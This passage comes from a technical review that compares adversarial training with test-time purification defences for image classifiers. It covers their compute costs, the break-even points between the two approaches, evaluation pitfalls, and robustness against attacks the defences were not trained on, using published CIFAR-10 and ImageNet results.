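On CIFAR-10, the advantage in clean accuracy is small and has since reversed, because Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reaches 93.68%. The difference is larger on ImageNet, although the most robust adversarially trained model in *NADD*'s comparison is one that Lee and Kim had already used for comparison in 2023. Undefended CLIP averages 67.13%; MAC lowers this by less than one point, and fine-tuning lowers it by at least eight. Fine-tuning CLIP takes relatively little computation, so the lost accuracy is a much better argument against it than the training required.

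How much clean accuracy matters depends on how common attacks are. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a majority vote does better than an adversarially trained network on clean images but worse under attack. With the accuracies given earlier and a share s of adversarial images, DiffPure (on the left) and the adversarially trained network have the same overall accuracy when

77.02 × (1 − s) + 29.69 × s = 68.46 × (1 − s) + 39.25 × s,

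which gives s ≈ 0.47. DiffPure makes fewer mistakes overall unless nearly half of the images are attacks. But that accuracy needs eight repairs per image, or about 33 seconds at the speed *NADD* measured, and an undefended model would do even better if attacks were very rare. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure if one successful attack causes serious harm, as it might at a security gate.

### Testing the defence

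Testing a slow defence properly takes a lot of compute, because the attack has to run the defence many times. PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step sends an image through the defence 4,000 times and computes a gradient each time. If the defence is a purifier with 100 denoising steps, attacking one image takes 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network, plus the backward passes. A 200-step attack on an ordinary classifier takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

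Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, timed attacks on V100 cards. Attacking one CIFAR-10 image defended by DiffPure took 593 seconds using BPDA with EOT and 3,633 seconds using PGD with EOT. At the PGD rate, testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take one card about 420 days. Testing 512 images, the number used in *NADD* and many other papers, would take about three weeks.

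Small samples make the results less certain. With 512 images and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about four points either way. Yeh and colleagues report 53.12% robust accuracy for their own purifier and 46.88% for DiffPure under PGD with EOT, which correspond to 17 and 15 images out of 32, or 34 and 30 out of 64. Even with 64 images, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

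Researchers can save time by approximating the gradient, but this can hide weaknesses. The original DiffPure test called its gradient solver once for all the denoising steps. When Yeh and colleagues called the solver separately for each step, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 76.56% to 64.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.88% to 28.13% on ImageNet.

Räber and colleagues excluded diffusion methods from their tests as "prohibitively expensive to evaluate at scale", since they normally used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The image compressors they tested are deterministic, so the attacks did not need to average over random draws.

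Yeh and colleagues designed their purifier to make attacks require more computation, which they count as a benefit. It repairs the image along two linked diffusion paths, and an attacker has to deal with both. Under BPDA with EOT, the attack took 6,881 seconds per image, nearly twelve times as long as against DiffPure, but accuracy was almost the same, at 81.25% compared with DiffPure's 80.92%. Under PGD with EOT, it took 22,722 seconds, or about six hours.

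The compute time these attacks need is a bigger burden for evaluators than for attackers. An attacker who wants to get one image past a filter can easily spend six hours on one GPU, but a researcher has to attack hundreds of images to get a meaningful estimate of robustness. The defender also has to run the more complicated purifier on every image, attacked or not.

An operator who reuses a purifier with a new classifier needs to test the whole system again, because DiffPure's accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack differed by about four points between two classifiers. Adversarially trained models also need retesting after each change, but AutoAttack can test them with its standard settings.

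### A break-even calculation

Since adversarial training costs more at the start and a test-time defence costs more per image, there is a number of images at which their total computation is equal. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Training on them for 100 epochs with three attack steps, and counting a backward pass as two forward passes, adds

3 × 3 × 100 × 1.28 million ≈ 1.15 billion forward passes

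to the cost of ordinary training. A defence that takes m times as long as the static model adds m − 1 passes per image, so it uses up the same amount after

1.15 billion / (m − 1) images.

This total is about 2.8 million images for contrastive repair, which was measured at 407 times normal inference, and about 165 million for the anti-adversary layer, at 8 times. A service that processes ten images a second would reach the first total in just over three days and the second in about six months.

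The totals fall by a third, to 1.9 million and 110 million, if the attack's backward pass counts as one forward pass, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' method. Their ten-step training adds 24 passes per image instead of nine, which raises the totals to about 7.6 million and 439 million. Single-step training lowers the totals, and free adversarial training almost eliminates the extra computation.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can download a suitable purifier for free. This is reasonable for everyday photographs, but a hospital that wanted to purify X-rays might have to train its own diffusion model. RobustBench also offers adversarially trained models for download. If one of them is suitable, the operator pays nothing for training, and the test-time defence costs more from the first image.

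Another assumption is that both approaches use classifiers of the same size, although adversarial training often benefits from a larger one. By Debenedetti and colleagues' count, one run of a WideResNet-70-16 takes 77.6 billion operations, compared with 10.5 billion for a WideResNet-28-10. In Lee and Kim's tests, the best adversarially trained model of the larger size was four percentage points more accurate under attack. That gain requires more than seven times as much computation per image, nearly as much as the anti-adversary layer.

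The multipliers come from CIFAR-10 and could differ on ImageNet. They only illustrate how much computation a defence can require, since neither defence made its model more robust. The calculation also doesn't measure how well each approach protects the model, and a defence that uses less computation is a saving only if it stops the same attacks.

For CLIP, the same calculation gives much smaller totals. MAC needs 22 passes per image, 21 more than undefended CLIP, so its extra passes reach the nine million in the fine-tuning example after about 430,000 images. R-TPT takes about 112 times as long as undefended CLIP and reaches the equivalent after about 81,000 images.

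### Which operators each approach suits

Test-time defences suit operators with few images to check. A clinic that classifies 2,000 scans a day would take nearly four years to reach 2.8 million, and a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter. A social network that receives ten million photographs a day would reach 2.8 million in about seven hours and 165 million in 17 days.

Test-time defences also suit operators who cannot retrain the model, perhaps because another company supplies it or they lack access to the training data. Räber and colleagues point out that repairing the image works with any classifier. These operators can only choose between a test-time defence and no defence.

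Operators have to repeat adversarial training each time they change the model, so frequent changes increase the total computation it needs. If a company replaces its model every month, the break-even totals apply to each month separately. Contrastive repair would then need less computation than three-step adversarial training if the company processed fewer than 2.8 million images a month.

Adversarial training is usually the better choice when answers must be fast or the device is small. A phone or a car's camera can run an adversarially trained network as quickly as an ordinary one of the same size, with no extra memory. Test-time defences may have to store a second network, and many also compute gradients for each image. Even a defence that doubles the running time halves the number of images a device can process in a given period and uses more battery energy per image.

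## Which defences hold against unseen attacks

Adversarial training's second supposed fault, according to Tsai and colleagues, is that it fails against unseen attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, make the narrower claim that its robustness is usually tied to the *family* of perturbations used in training. These claims differ because an attack can be unseen in at least five senses:

1. a new algorithm that searches the same set of permitted changes;
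2. a larger budget in the same norm;
3. another norm, such as L2 after training with L∞;
4. another kind of change, such as bending the image, recolouring it, covering part of it with a patch, or altering it smoothly over wide areas;
5. new images or a new task.

Adversarial training copes well with new algorithms but badly with other norms and other kinds of change.

### New algorithms and larger budgets

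If the attack used in adversarial training comes close to finding the highest loss within the perturbation budget, other attacks with the same budget should lower accuracy only slightly more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their networks against ten-step PGD. They note that accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks, tends to be only about one percentage point lower than under 40-step PGD. Their best model's 73.71% accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so it reflects several attacks that weren't used in training.

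Tsai and colleagues' own results also contradict the broad claim. At 8/255, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 did about as well under BIM as under PGD, and better under FGSM. The exception is single-step training, because the attack used in training can be too weak to approach the worst-case loss.

A larger budget is harder for any defence. The same ResNet-50 lost more than half of its remaining accuracy when the PGD budget doubled to 16/255. An operator can train for a larger budget, but this may weaken the network elsewhere. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured the effect on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. For each attack, they compared a network's accuracy with that of networks trained against the attack itself:

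score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks the defences were not trained on: an L1 attack, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow, and a texture called Gabor noise.

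| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 made the network better against L∞ attacks and worse against everything else. An evaluator who looked only at L∞ results would have chosen the wrong network for defending against an unpredictable attacker.

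Test-time defences have a similar problem with attack budgets. When *ReACT-CLIP* tested noise-based correction for CLIP, strong attacks required much more noise than weak ones, and the extra noise lowered clean accuracy. Changing such a setting is far easier than retraining a network, but the operator has to know whether to raise or lower it.

### From one norm to another

An L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change 16 values by a quarter of their range each. Training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 never includes changes this concentrated, because no value can move by more than about 3% of its range. An L1 budget favours even more concentrated changes.

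Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks against one type of attack at a time and tested each network against all four types. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly so that the picture bends, and the recolouring attack alters its colours. The last column is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

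| Training | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Robustness carries over better from L2 to L∞ than from L∞ to L2. The L2-trained network is within ten points of the L∞-trained one under L∞ attack, but the L∞-trained network is nearly 29 points behind under L2 attack. The gap under L2 attack is wider on ImageNet-100, where Laidlaw and colleagues chose budgets that people found about equally noticeable. L∞ training gave 55.7% accuracy under L∞ attack and 3.7% under L2 attack, while L2 training gave 46.1% and 41.0%. L2 training also does better on Kang and colleagues' scores.

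These networks are from 2020 or earlier, and the best CIFAR-10 models are now far more robust to L∞ attacks. They are probably more accurate under the other attacks too, but an operator can't infer by how much from their L∞ robustness alone.

### Bending, recolouring and weather

Training on L∞ attacks protects the CIFAR-10 network against recolouring but hardly at all against spatial changes. Bending an image can change many pixel values by large amounts, especially at edges, even though the picture looks almost the same. Training on spatial changes gives almost no protection against L∞ or L2 attacks.

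Whether robustness appears to transfer to an unseen attack can also depend on the attack's size. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic distortions, but this robustness disappeared as the distortions grew.

A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the six attacks with eight that are not limited by any norm on the pixels. The new set includes elastic warping, JPEG changes, snow and Gabor noise, and adds wood-grain patterns, colour glitches, coloured polygons and uneven pixelation. The attacker has full access to the model, and the defender may not train on any of the eight. The table gives each model's accuracy on ImageNet.

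| Model | Clean | PGD, L∞ 4/255 | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary with extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

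Adversarial training generalises a little to unseen attacks, raising the ResNet-50's average from 1.6% to between 10% and 14%. But the highest average belongs to DINOv2, a large transformer pre-trained on a huge image collection without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large reaches 19.2% despite having no L∞ robustness. Both models are much larger than a ResNet-50, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of size and data.

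The averages also don't show which attacks each model resists best. The L∞-trained ViT-base keeps 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 8.1% under coloured polygons, while DINOv2 keeps 14.3% and 46.2% respectively. Combining large-scale pre-training with adversarial training might therefore protect against more attacks than either does alone.

### Training for several attacks at once

One remedy is to train on every attack the defender can think of. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the four CIFAR-10 attacks. Picking one at random for each training step left only 0.7% of images safe from all four. Averaging the losses from all four raised this to 14.7%, and training on whichever attack caused the highest loss raised it to 21.4%.

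The last two methods multiply training time by the number of attacks, so they were too slow to try on ImageNet-100. The network trained on the highest loss kept only 25.7% accuracy under L∞ attack, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on L∞ attacks alone. This approach still requires the defender to list the attacks beforehand.

Laidlaw and colleagues' alternative, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), replaces the norm with an estimate of how different two images look. It runs both images through a network and compares the activations in all its layers:

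d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of activations after rescaling. Training then follows the usual pattern, except that the attacker must keep d, instead of a pixel norm, within the budget.

To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three sizes, the distance computed with AlexNet, an older image network, correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Pixel norms gave very different distances to attacks that people found equally noticeable, so a single L∞ or L2 budget would have to be impractically large to cover them all.

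PAT can compute the distance with the network it is training or with AlexNet. The AlexNet version correctly classified 27.8% of CIFAR-10 images under all four attacks, without training on any of them. It took a quarter of the training time of the highest-loss method. Its accuracy under the spatial attack was 64.5%, compared with 53.9% for the network trained on that attack. On ImageNet-100, where a JPEG-based attack was added as a fifth, the version that used its own network correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

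PAT is less accurate than ordinary adversarial training on clean images and on the attacks that ordinary adversarial training defends against best. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version has 71.6% accuracy on clean images and 28.7% under L∞ attack, which are 15 and 20 points lower than the L∞-trained network's results.

PAT also fails against the strongest attack designed for its own distance. The Lagrangian perceptual attack, which allows any change that keeps d within the budget, reduced the PAT networks' accuracy to between 1.6% and 9.8% on the two datasets. PAT trains on a faster, cruder version of this attack. It improves robustness to spatial and recolouring attacks, but it doesn't make a network robust to every change that people would overlook. Laidlaw and colleagues don't claim that PAT defends against patches, which they exclude because people can see them.

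### New images and new tasks

Robustness from adversarial training can carry over to images from a different source than the training images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling formula to networks trained on synthetic images, and these networks were robust on real CIFAR-10 photographs. This is an easy case of transfer because the synthetic images show the same ten classes as the photographs.

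Transfer from CIFAR-10 to medical scans would be much harder, and tests of CLIP come closer to that. Adversarial fine-tuning with PMG-AFT made CLIP more robust on new tasks but lowered its average clean accuracy on them by about 19 percentage points.

Test-time defences depend on the dataset in other ways. TTC's single threshold worked much better on some datasets than on ImageNet. A purifier needs a generative model of the kind of image it repairs, and repair is riskier when classes are harder to tell apart. In one of Wesego and Rooshenas's tests, their purifier lowered clean accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10, from 94.78% to 90.62%, and by nearly eight on CIFAR-100, from 81.55% to 73.78%.

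### What DRAM and DiffPure were tested on

Tsai and colleagues present DRAM as a defence against unforeseen attacks. Its masked autoencoder trains only on clean images, so all eight test attacks were new to it. But the eight differ mainly in algorithm and budget. Five follow the gradient under an L∞ budget (FGSM and PGD at two budget sizes each, and BIM at one). Two more, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, have an L2 budget of 1. The paper lists the eighth, AutoAttack, without a norm or budget, but it is also a set of norm-bounded attacks. None of the eight warps or recolours the image, adds a patch, or makes a broad, smooth change.

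These tests therefore leave out the kinds of change that adversarial training handles worst. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 in the same experiment was also robust to attacks it wasn't trained on. It did best on the two L2 attacks, probably because their budget was so small.

DiffPure was tested against a wider range of attacks than DRAM, including a spatial attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports robust accuracy against unseen threats up to 36 percentage points higher than the latest adversarial training methods achieved. The attacker also had more information than in DRAM's tests, because it could use gradients computed through the whole purification process.

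However, those gradients came from the adjoint method, which had made DiffPure look much more robust to PGD than it was. An attacker can compute the gradients of an adversarially trained network exactly, so the comparison on unseen threats probably favoured DiffPure too. It is unknown how much of the 36 points would remain under a stronger attack.

One later result does support DiffPure's claim. Kassis and colleagues report that the spatial attack cannot defeat diffusion purification combined with a majority vote without making noticeable changes to the image. Adversarial training with L∞ or L2 budgets did very badly against that attack. An operator who expected only spatially distorted images would have good reason to choose the purifier.

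### Low-frequency changes

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack for the weakness they suspected in diffusion purification. Most attacks change each pixel separately, which produces a fine grain. Theirs makes smooth (low-frequency) changes across neighbouring pixels. It limits how different the image may look by using a perceptual distance similar to the one in PAT instead of a pixel norm.

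DiffPure's noise hides broad changes in light and colour poorly. On CIFAR-10, the noise moves each pixel value by about 41 of the 255 steps. Over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, it mostly cancels out and moves the average by only about 2.6 steps (41/16), so a uniform shift of 8 steps still stands out. The diffusion model also has to keep broad differences in light and colour because they make up much of the picture, whereas it can remove fine grain with less risk.

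The table shows robust accuracy under this attack, with a majority vote over 128 repairs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. GDMP is the guided purifier from 2022.

| Dataset | Classifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
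| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |

The highest figure, 3.13%, is eight images out of 256. DiffPure had kept 39.45% with the same classifier when it voted over ten repairs and the attack was norm-bounded. Part of the fall may come from larger pixel changes, which the perceptual limit allows where people are unlikely to notice them. The attacked images still have to look like the originals, so the result is a serious problem for using purification as a defence against all changes that people cannot see.

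Adversarial training does not protect against attacks of this general type. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of their L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to 0.0% and that of their L2-trained one to 0.3%. The two studies used different perceptual limits, so they don't show which approach fails first.

Wesego and Rooshenas report a purifier that survives the low-frequency attack. Their method, TARO, moves the image step by step towards a target built from two denoised versions of it:

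target = u_coarse + γ × (u_fine − u_coarse).

The coarse version comes from adding and removing a lot of noise, which suppresses the attack but blurs details. The fine version uses less noise, so it keeps more of both the attack and the details. Setting γ to 1.5 moves the target past the fine version, which exaggerates the details that the coarse version lost. TARO-2-AA extends the method with a second model of adversarial perturbations, trained on generated attacks and taken from AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers.

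Under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, TARO-2-AA kept 90.10% accuracy and AAOpt kept 85.41%, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0%. Each of the three trials used 64 images. TARO-2-AA kept 94.7% accuracy on images made to attack DiffPure, so the direct attack at least passes the basic check of doing more damage than a transferred one.

The 90.10% accuracy may overstate TARO-2-AA's robustness. It is close to the method's clean accuracy of about 93%, so the attack barely worked. That attack was designed for purifiers that add noise and remove it, and a method that optimises the image may need a different one. Measured accuracy for this family of defences depends on the attack used. The basic form of TARO kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with an approximate gradient, but 71.09% under AutoAttack through the full repair, in a test on 128 images. TARO-2-AA kept 87.50% in the same AutoAttack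 test, which is more encouraging, but nobody has yet published an independent attack on it.

### Does clean training make a defence attack-agnostic?

A purifier trained without adversarial examples cannot overfit to a training attack, but that doesn't show how well it resists any particular attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* argues that purifiers can stop unseen threats because their training involves neither the attack nor the classifier. However, an ordinary classifier also trains only on clean images, and almost every attack defeats it.

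Purifiers and adversarially trained networks are both fixed once in use, so an attacker can study them and move last. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the whole defence and adjusts the weights in response, so the network has already been exposed to strong attacks from at least one family. A purifier that trains on clean images has no such exposure, and nothing in its training specifically keeps the whole system's loss low under an informed attack. The low-frequency attack shows what can happen when somebody designs an attack for a particular purifier.

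A defence's settings also reflect assumptions about the attack. DiffPure, for example, used different amounts of noise for L∞ and L2 attacks. The basic form of TARO trains on no attacks, yet its accuracy fell from 88.27% under L∞ attack at 8/255 to 69.21% under L2 attack at 0.5. People criticise adversarial training for the same kind of failure between norms.

Wesego and Rooshenas largely fixed this by adding a term that makes the coarse and fine versions agree. In their tests with γ at 1.5, the revised method had 87.82% accuracy under L∞ attack and 89.05% under L2 attack, so one setting worked for both norms. They still advise choosing the settings for each threat model, which an operator can do only for attacks that are already known.

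Not training a purifier on particular attacks helps most against attackers who don't know about the defence. If they use many different methods, the operator does not have to predict which ones, and can adjust the purifier without retraining the classifier. The two purifiers that survived the low-frequency attack, in which the attacker knew about the defence, both contain a model trained on generated attacks. If they survived because of that model, they lack purification's supposed advantage of not depending on training attacks, and they may be weak against attacks unlike those in the model's training data.
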